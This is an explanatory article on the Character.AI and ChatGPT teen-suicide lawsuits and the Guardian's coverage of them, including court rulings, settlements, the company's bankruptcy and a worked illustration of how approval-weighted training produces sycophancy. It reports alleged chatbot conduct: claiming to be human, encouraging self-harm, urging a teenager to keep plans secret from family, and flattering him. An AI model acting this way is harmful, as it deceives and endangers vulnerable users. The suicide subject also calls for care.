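# The Guardian's Reporting on the Character.AI and ChatGPT Teen-Suicide Lawsuits

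## What the Guardian reported and what such reports rest on

The Guardian, a British daily newspaper with a large readership online and in the United States, has covered American lawsuits in which families blame chatbots for their children's deaths. One of the children, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the service Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. Another, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of exchanges with ChatGPT. His parents sued its maker, OpenAI, that August.

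Both families describe the product as more of a confidant than a tool. A companion chatbot is one that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Character.AI is designed for this kind of use, since its users talk to characters that they or others have created, from historical figures to generic friends and therapists. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but it becomes a companion chatbot when someone treats it as one.

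Hengesbach and Winters (2026) report in *No license required*, a study for two American consumer-advocacy groups, that Character.AI has more than 20 million users a month and ChatGPT more than 800 million a week. They cite a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried a companion chatbot, and a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. They attribute this attachment partly to the chatbots' design. The bots write in the first person and may claim to be human. Character.AI's screen looks like an ordinary messaging app without timestamps, and the company emails users to prompt them to resume conversations.

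### Complaint, ruling, settlement

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which states the plaintiff's allegations before any court has tested them. The plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a newspaper that reprints those messages passes on their selection. OpenAI raised this objection in the Raine case, writing that the complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company then gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check OpenAI's selection either.

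The defendant may file a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case early because the claims would fail in law even if the alleged facts were true. The judge therefore assumes those facts are true when considering the motion, and letting the case proceed does not establish what the chatbot did or what effect it had. In the Setzer case, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. This was an important legal ruling, but it was not a finding that Character.AI had caused a death.

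Plaintiffs in these cases also rely on product liability, the rule that a maker can owe damages for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. They argue that a chatbot is a product and that its design is defective. Another relevant US law, Section 230, generally shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, but it fits chatbots poorly because the disputed words come from the company's own model. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes developers' liability as largely unresolved in the US courts during 2025, and notes that by October 2025 no court had decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content.

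Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits from several families, including Setzer's mother, on undisclosed terms. A settlement usually leads to a dismissal with prejudice, which bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claims again. It does not prove the allegations, although people often read it as a confession. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the prospect of having to disclose internal files.

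### The reports on record

The list below comes from works that cite or discuss the Guardian's articles, not from the articles themselves. It can establish that an article appeared, when, and on what subject, but neither the list nor the headlines are enough to judge the paper's tone or balance.

- 9 November 2024: Dan Milmo on a warning to technology firms from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, after users built chatbots imitating two dead teenagers, Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell.
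- 29 August 2025: a piece on Adam Raine, ChatGPT and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to which Hengesbach and Winters link in their summary of the lawsuits.
- 26 November 2025: Robert Booth on the court filing in which OpenAI attributed Raine's death to his "misuse" of ChatGPT.
- 18 December 2025: a piece on research by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support.
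- 8 January 2026: the agreement by Google and Character.AI to settle, an article that appears in the references of *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026).
- 4 March 2026: Dara Kerr on a suit against Google over the death of a 36-year-old man who had used its Gemini chatbot.
- 11 June 2026: Blake Montgomery on a Canadian mother's suit against OpenAI over the death of her 24-year-old daughter.

This is a minimum, since a newspaper of the Guardian's size will have published more on the subject than other writers have cited. The dates show that the subject widened during 2026, from teenagers to adults and from suicide to other deaths. In May, Anna Betts reported a suit against OpenAI by the family of a man killed in a shooting at a Florida university. In November, Eric Berger reported another suit against the company, by the parents of a woman who died of a seizure.

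The contents of Booth's November 2025 report are the easiest to establish from secondary sources. PC Gamer relays the report's account of the filing at some length, quotes the passage about misuse, and includes images of the same filing posted by a Washington Post reporter. PC Gamer's writer is openly angry with OpenAI, but the quoted passage comes from the company's own lawyers, so the anger does not make it less reliable as evidence of what OpenAI argued.

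Readers could easily mistake the Observer's long investigation into chatbots and mental illness for Guardian reporting. The Observer was the Guardian's Sunday sister paper for decades, but Guardian Media Group sold it to Tortoise Media in April 2025, a year before the investigation appeared. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) reproduces the investigation. The reporters found 26 or more cases, some of them lawsuits, in which people blamed a chatbot for a death or for severe damage to someone's mental health, and 14 of these were continuing. They separately counted another 376 cases that people had reported about themselves or their families to the Human Line, a support group.

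### The contract with OpenAI

The Guardian also does business with OpenAI, one of the companies in these lawsuits. On 14 February 2025, six months before the Raine family sued, Guardian Media Group and OpenAI announced a content partnership. OpenAI (2025) said ChatGPT's users, then 300 million a week, would get access to Guardian journalism and extended summaries of it, with attribution and links to the paper. The Guardian would introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, across the company and use it to develop products and tools.

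OpenAI's announcement does not mention payment. Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication, reported that the Guardian is paid for the use of its work, without giving a sum, and that the deal covers the paper's archive as well as new reporting. Press Gazette also listed other publishers that had licensed their work to OpenAI, including the Financial Times, Axel Springer, Hearst and News Corp. It listed The New York Times, The Intercept and Mumsnet among those suing OpenAI for using their work without permission.

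A publisher that receives money from OpenAI and readers from ChatGPT has a potential conflict of interest when it covers allegations that ChatGPT contributed to a child's death, because it has a reason to avoid offending the company. This could affect coverage even if nobody gives an order, since an editor might hesitate over a headline without knowing why. A publisher can also have a reason to favor coverage that hurts OpenAI. The New York Times reports on the same lawsuits while it fights the company in court, so there are fewer large newspapers with no stake in OpenAI's fortunes than readers might expect.

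Neither OpenAI nor Press Gazette describes any condition on what the Guardian may publish, and neither offers evidence that the deal affected coverage. Both were writing when the deal was new, so they could hardly have had such evidence. The little evidence available points mildly against an effect. Nine months into the partnership, the Guardian ran Booth's report on the misuse defence, which other outlets picked up as an embarrassment to OpenAI. But one article proves little, and a real test would compare the quantity, prominence and wording of stories about OpenAI in papers with and without such contracts, before and after they signed. Until someone makes that comparison, the deal remains a potential conflict of interest that readers ought to know about.

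### What press coverage of chatbot harm rests on

The Guardian's coverage, slanted or not, relies on the same source material as other outlets' coverage. Hudon, Van-Han-Alex Chung and Pénélope Bernier examined this material in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026). They ran Google News searches such as "ChatGPT suicide" and "AI chatbot psychosis" and screened the first 100 results of each. They kept articles in English or French from recognised news outlets that described a specific person whose mental health had reportedly worsened around the time of using a chatbot. Of 214 articles, they kept 71, which covered 36 distinct cases. Two people coded each one and settled their differences by discussion.

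For each news article, they recorded the kind of evidence it offered and the words it used to connect the chatbot with the harm. They had data on both points for 61 of the 71 articles. They did not check, or set out to check, the stories against medical or court records.

| Main evidence in the article | Articles | Of these, used "alleged" |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 34 | 23 |
| Family testimony | 8 | 2 |
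| Lawsuit or complaint | 7 | 6 |
| Several kinds | 4 | 0 |
| Police or medical documents | 1 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 7 | 2 |
| All | 61 | 33 |

Of these articles, 56% relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied on police or medical documents. Chat logs are good evidence of what a user and a program wrote to each other. They are much weaker evidence of why a person died, which also depends on the person's medical history and life outside the chat. The logs are also less separate from the lawsuits than the table suggests. Hudon and co-authors point out that litigation supplies journalists with ready documents, including chat transcripts, so some of the 34 articles may rest on extracts that a plaintiff's lawyers chose.

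The researchers had expected many articles to claim more about causes than their evidence allowed. The results only partly supported this. Reporters wrote "alleged" in 33 of the 61 articles, "contributed to" in 14 and "caused" in just five. They were most careful when the source was a complaint and less careful with family testimony. But only four of all 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, so an article could use "alleged" throughout and still give readers only one possible cause.

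All these figures count articles, not people. If ten newspapers report one boy's death, that death appears in the table ten times, while a case that only a local station covered appears once. Among articles with the relevant data, 19 of 21 about minors described a fatal outcome, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. The high share for minors reflects which stories about young people reach the news, and does not mean that nine in ten young people who come to harm with a chatbot die. Lawsuits strongly influence which stories are covered, and 42 of the 45 articles with data on legal action mentioned one.

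For the same reason, the review cannot show how common such harm is. Calculating a rate requires the total number of chatbot users, which a collection of news stories does not provide. According to the Observer's investigation, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. This figure counts signs in conversations, by a method OpenAI has not disclosed, and does not show whether the chatbot made anyone worse.

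The sample omits the first reports of the two best-known cases, the Setzer and Raine suits. The team searched for articles from November 2022 onwards, but every article they included dates from between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. The most likely explanation is that Google News favours recent stories and the team stopped at the hundredth result, though they do not discuss this.

It is uncertain whether the sample includes the Guardian, because Hudon and co-authors name no outlets in their text and leave the list of articles to an appendix. Five of the 71 articles came from British outlets and 48 from American ones, so if they classed the Guardian as British, it can account for at most five. The review describes the kind of journalism the Guardian was publishing in those months but does not measure the Guardian's own coverage.

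### The WHO's guidance on reporting suicide

The World Health Organization's guide to reporting on suicide, *Preventing suicide: a resource for media professionals*, predates chatbots and was last revised in 2023. The WHO publishes it because researchers have repeatedly found that suicides can rise after prominent or detailed coverage of a suicide. Stories about people who came through a crisis may have the opposite effect.

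Under the guide, journalists should not describe the method, name the place, give the story undue prominence or repeat it needlessly. They should keep sensational language out of the headline, and should not present suicide as a solution to a problem or reduce a death to a single cause. They should also include accurate information about where to get help. In the United States, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline is available by call or text at 988, and in the UK and Ireland, Samaritans is available on 116 123.

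Some of what Hudon and co-authors coded overlaps with this guide, though they did not grade the articles they studied against it. They found helplines or other crisis resources in 18 of the 71 articles and judged 29 of the headlines alarmist. On both counts, the coverage falls well short of what the WHO asks.

The WHO's advice on reporting suicide methods is harder to follow when covering lawsuits. A complaint is a public document, and if it alleges that a chatbot gave a teenager harmful information, the plaintiff's lawyers have good reason to quote that information in full. A reporter can instead write that, according to the family, the chatbot discussed methods when it should have stopped the conversation. The omitted details would not help readers understand who may be liable, and they are what the WHO most wants kept out of print.

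The advice on single causes is more awkward to follow, because each side in court has an interest in how the story is told. A family suing a chatbot company has to connect the product with the death, so its complaint will focus on the product. The company will point to other causes, as OpenAI did when it cited Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. A journalist who follows the WHO and mentions other factors therefore repeats material that helps the defence, while one who omits them gives only the plaintiff's account. But reporting several causes does not necessarily favour the company. In American civil law, a defendant can be liable for a harm that also had other causes, so a troubled history does not by itself refute the claim that a chatbot made matters worse.

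## The Character.AI case: Sewell Setzer

Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, was the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The Project is one of two groups that represented her. The case settled after a federal judge ruled at length on how American law applies to a chatbot's words and design.

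### A service for role play, with ties to Google

According to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, users made most of the characters on Character.AI. To make one, a user typed in a name, a description and a definition, then kept the character private or shared it. Users could also write a persona for themselves, which changed how characters treated them. Conversations had no script or set end. The user wrote a line of speech or described an action, and the company's language model continued the scene in the character's voice.

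Garcia alleged that even a user-made character depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. This allegation left less room for a Section 230 defence. Her lawyers also tried to prevent that defence by stating in the complaint that the company itself provided the content.

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021. At Google they had worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, and had wanted to release it. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. In May 2023 the company became a Google Cloud customer, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders and several of their colleagues.

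This history comes largely from Garcia's allegations, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised them in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Reuters independently reports the licence and the rehiring. The parties disagreed about whether Google had helped build the product.

### What Garcia alleged

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024, and amended her complaint that November. She alleged that her son started using the app in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. He also used a character presented as a licensed therapist.

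According to the complaint, Setzer withdrew to his bedroom, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone, which he found five days later. Shortly before he died, he wrote to one of the characters about coming home to it, and its reply encouraged him.

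Garcia believes that the app caused her son's death. The last messages do not themselves mention death, and a program that did not detect his meaning could have produced the same reply to continue a love scene. That explanation would not clear the company, because a chatbot that stays in character with a child in danger is close to the defect she alleged.

She criticized the design more for imitating a person than for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and displayed moving dots as if they were typing. When asked, many insisted that they were real people. The app did not verify ages, and users could not report problems or exclude indecent content. Until summer 2024, its age rating allowed children of 12.

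The original complaint, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), asserted that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost. It mainly claimed strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, for both the product's design and its lack of warnings. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* lists the other claims, including negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

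### The defendants' replies

Character Technologies moved to dismiss the amended complaint in January 2025, arguing that its characters' words were speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive, and that every claim therefore failed. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts have "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss such suits, including those over suicides by minors. The institute considers that argument well supported by precedent.

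The defendants also argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply, and that they had no special relationship with Setzer that would oblige them to protect him. Google added that it had not made or distributed Character.AI, and that investing in a company and selling it computing services did not make Google responsible for the company's conduct. The founders denied that a Florida court had jurisdiction over them.

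### Judge Conway's order

In an order signed on 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but told the defendants what they had to answer. She did not settle the founders' objection. She allowed Garcia to gather evidence that the founders and the company were in effect the same, and said the founders could object again after 90 days.

The judge accepted two possible grounds for Google's liability. One treats Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, such a maker can be liable if it substantially helps to integrate its part into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the product could not have existed without Google's processors. Her claim on this ground would have failed if she had alleged only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google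 had made public.

The other ground was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of its own models, and Judge Conway thought this made it plausible that Google knew Character.AI was defective. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided terrorists by running a service open to everyone. Judge Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI.

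The inference about knowledge is a stretch, because worrying about LaMDA in 2021 is not the same as knowing about another company's later app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done to correct the problems.

Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' free-speech rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media without showing how they were alike. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and other devices.

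Judge Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a content moderation case. Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI model. Character.AI's output looked closer to that situation, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at this stage.

The judge did not rule out that chatbot output was speech, and she could have returned to the question with more evidence. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. The critics have a point, because a reader can take ideas from a text regardless of what produced it, and the judge had already accepted that the company could argue for its users' right to receive speech. FIRE also notes that a defendant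 has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Courts generally do not treat words, images or ideas as products, and they have rejected product claims over the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver, and Conway took the same approach.

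The missing age checks are clearly a matter of design, and a character's opinions are not. The human mannerisms are harder to classify. The judge counted them as design choices, but the app expressed some of them in words, so a trial would have had to separate the harm caused by a character's manner from the harm caused by what it said.

She then took the remaining disputed claims in turn.

| Claim | Result | Judge Conway's reasoning |
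|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Survived | The defendants had no custody of Setzer, but releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Breach of a Florida law against online sexual exploitation of children | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the dangers |
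| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly claimed to be real people, and Setzer allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | The access he received may not have been fair payment for his fees and personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The case involved no physical contact, and the conduct was aimed at Setzer, not at his mother, who was not present |

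Judge Conway did not find that the app caused Setzer's death. As The Dispatch notes, a ruling at this stage does not decide the merits. She heard no medical evidence and did not weigh the app's effect against Setzer's diagnosis or anything else in his life. She wrote that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, might disprove the allegation that Google had received his data.

### The ban on minors and the settlement

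Garcia (2025) also submitted written testimony to the Senate in September 2025, objecting to a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The next month, while her suit was still pending, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18.

The ban ended the activity at the centre of her complaint, at least for users the company could identify as minors. It was not an admission of fault, and American rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective. This is partly so that companies do not delay improvements for fear of losing in court.

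On 7 January 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, a docket page for a suit filed in September 2025, describes the settled cases as covering injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers.

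The Florida court immediately dismissed Garcia's case provisionally. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. According to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the settlement was still pending in late February, and an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the money. Moen's docket summary in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) dates the dismissal of the settled Character.AI cases to October 2026. The dismissal was presumably with prejudice, as is usual after a settlement.

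Because the parties settled, no jury considered whether Character.AI had contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning. The questions of speech and of Google's responsibility for a product that its former engineers built remain unresolved. Her ruling that the app could be a product under Florida law is a trial judge's decision, so other judges may follow it but do not have to. According to Moen, as of late October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

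### Kentucky's suit

The day after the settlement became public, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed a lawsuit that the families' agreements did not cover. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes a consumer-protection action in state court against Character Technologies and its founders, with five counts and a demand for $2,000 per wilful violation. Kentucky alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm, and that it collected children's data without their parents' consent. The state also says that some characters imitated figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*.

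Coleman's office, which had blacked out many of the details, filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026 and shared it with Reuters. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several alleged exchanges from 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. The state also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had urged them to kill themselves.

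If the transcripts are genuine, the service produced dangerous replies months after Garcia sued, though the transcripts do not show how often this happened. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear and that the state did not give the ages of everyone involved, though it alleges that at least some were children.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but it has said it prioritises its users' safety. A Google spokesman said Google had no role in developing Character.AI's products. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. This is weak evidence about how the characters behaved in 2025, because the company had since added safety measures.

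### Bankruptcy and sale

On 12 October 2026, five days after the unredacted filing, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Preparations had begun before the unredacted filing. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the company published in November, refers to an agreement with Disney dated 18 September.

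The headline of CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) emphasizes the lawsuits. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company mainly blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The lawsuits were probably one cause among several, and nothing public shows how much the settlements cost.

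Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company and leaves claimants to seek payment from its remaining assets. A state can usually continue a case to enforce consumer law, but it cannot collect money damages or penalties outside the bankruptcy process. Character Technologies also asked to sell its assets without the buyer taking on existing claims.

The company announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, its brand and its models. Of that, $24.7 million was in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims.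 According to Kentucky, Disney had once demanded that the company remove Disney characters. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

The sale also put the ban on minors in doubt. In October, 40 state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Under the terms announced in December, accounts of users under 18 will not transfer to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, which has said it will maintain the platform's safety standards. These terms cover existing accounts and would not by themselves stop a new owner from admitting teenagers again.

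## The ChatGPT case: Adam Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine's lawsuit over the death of their son Adam is still open, unlike Megan Garcia's. It also differs in that it concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant that Adam first used for homework.

### What the family alleges

The Raines sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, by their lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues (2025), names three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants, along with unnamed employees and investors.

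According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. He also asked about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he wrote about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. ChatGPT offered to explore these feelings but did not suggest a mental health professional. In December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, and ChatGPT treated this as common among anxious people. The family alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources.

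The lawyers say that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and that the exchange eventually passed 650 messages a day. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side that Adam chose to show him. When he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep them within the chat. He died on 11 April 2025, hours after a conversation in which, his parents allege, ChatGPT helped him prepare.

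Matthew Raine (2025) told the Senate that the family "had no idea Adam was suicidal". When Adam's parents got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for signs of self-harm, flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. But according to the complaint, the system gave a risk score of zero to a photograph that Adam sent on the morning he died. If these figures are right, OpenAI could have noticed that he was in danger, although automatic scores do not show that any employee knew.

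The lawyers count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. This difference is also less damning than they suggest, because a chatbot usually writes much more than its user and every recommendation of a suicide helpline could add to its total.

The family makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability and two for negligence, with each pair covering the design and the lack of warnings. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and a survival action, which lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* keeps all seven. Besides damages, the family wants the court to order age verification and parental controls. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that the family also wants OpenAI to delete models built from conversations with Adam and other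 minors without appropriate safeguards.

### The launch and design of GPT-4o

Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. His parents allege that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May, a day before Google was due to present a competing model, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

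Some of this comes from press reports and people who worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team and resigned days after the launch, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". However, his team worked on catastrophic risks to humanity, not on how a chatbot should talk to a distressed teenager.

A longer review probably wouldn't have found the problem either. The lawyers infer from a later OpenAI document that the company had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions, and that the model scored 100% on refusing instructions for self-harm. Several more weeks of this testing would presumably have produced the same score. The more damaging allegation is that OpenAI used the wrong kind of test, since Adam's conversations lasted for months.

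The family argues that several features of ChatGPT's design fostered Adam's dependence on it. ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, stored personal details and used them in later replies. The model wrote as if it had feelings, validated what Adam told it and encouraged him to continue. The lawyers also point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It required the model to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources but, they allege, also required it to assume good intentions and not ask users to clarify their intent.

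They contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT refused outright to reproduce a book or song lyrics. The comparison suggests that OpenAI could have made refusals firmer, but it does not show what a good refusal would have been. Abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person carries dangers that withholding song lyrics does not, though a chatbot can refuse to discuss methods and still respond kindly.

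### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that a full reading of the chats shows that the death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". According to OpenAI, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

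MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. This is hard to reconcile with his father's testimony, but Adam may have approached people outside the family or hinted at his distress in ways that nobody understood.

OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, and noted that its policies prohibit using the service for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer reported that the filing also lists unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable and improper use. Defendants often plead every defence they might need, so the list does not show how much OpenAI would rely on misuse at trial.

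Misuse is generally a good defence to a product claim only when the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI evidently foresaw that someone might use its chatbot for self-harm, because it wrote a rule against it. OpenAI could reply that the rule and the referrals to help show that it took reasonable care, but that argument would help more against the negligence claims than against the strict liability claims.

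The company also invoked Section 230, despite that law's poor fit with text from its own model.

The evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts is a more serious problem for the family. If Adam was already in danger before he used ChatGPT, his parents have to show that the chatbot made a difference to that danger. But OpenAI knows about these thoughts at least partly because he typed them into ChatGPT. Those messages support its argument about causation, and they also suggest that its systems had enough information to treat him as vulnerable.

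### Referrals and harmful replies in the same chats

The two sides' accounts of the chats conflict less than they seem to. The family's lawyers concede that ChatGPT sometimes supplied crisis resources, and OpenAI's count of referrals does not rule out harmful replies. An Oman Observer feature reports that Matthew Raine repeatedly saw helpline messages when he read the chats, particularly where his son had asked for specific information.

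The Washington Post later counted 74 warnings against suicide from ChatGPT and 243 mentions of one method, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI puts the number of warnings at more than 100, but it includes suggestions to talk to trusted people, so the two may have counted different things. The Post relied on an analysis that the family's lawyers supplied, according to the passage that Currier (2025) quotes.

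Neither total is enough to judge the chatbot's conduct. A hundred referrals would be a strong record over a few hundred messages, but the family describes days with more than 650. It also matters what ChatGPT did after giving a helpline number. The referral was part of a working safeguard if ChatGPT then refused to discuss methods, but did little to protect Adam if it answered the question anyway, as the family alleges.

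Checking this requires the whole conversation, which OpenAI filed under seal. On 17 December, the company updated its statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to say that the family wanted only a selected part to stay sealed, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest. Later that month, the Post reported that the full conversations were still not public. There are decent reasons to keep a dead teenager's private messages out of public view.

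### How training can produce sycophancy

The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's darkest thoughts. A model can do this without anyone programming it to flatter people, because ordinary training can make it sycophantic.

OpenAI described its training method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company takes a model trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others concern whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal has.

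This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a user asks a model to support a bad idea, and the model can either challenge the idea or agree with it. Each answer gets one score for quality and another for approval, and the reward is their weighted average.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward with 20% weight on approval | Reward with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
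| Agreeable | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With 20% of the weight on approval, the challenging answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 and wins. The agreeable answer wins when approval has more than about 29% of the weight, as it does at 50%. Training repeats such comparisons across many prompts, so a modest change in these weights can shift the model's general manner.

Someone in distress may well prefer an answer that agrees with them. A thumbs-up records that preference at the time, not whether the answer had helped them a week later.

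The family's lawyers write that OpenAI "engineered" GPT-4o to flatter users and keep them talking. The same behaviour could have arisen without intent, because the company rewarded popular answers and did not check the result carefully enough. That could still support a claim for defective design or negligence, since neither requires an intention to harm.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

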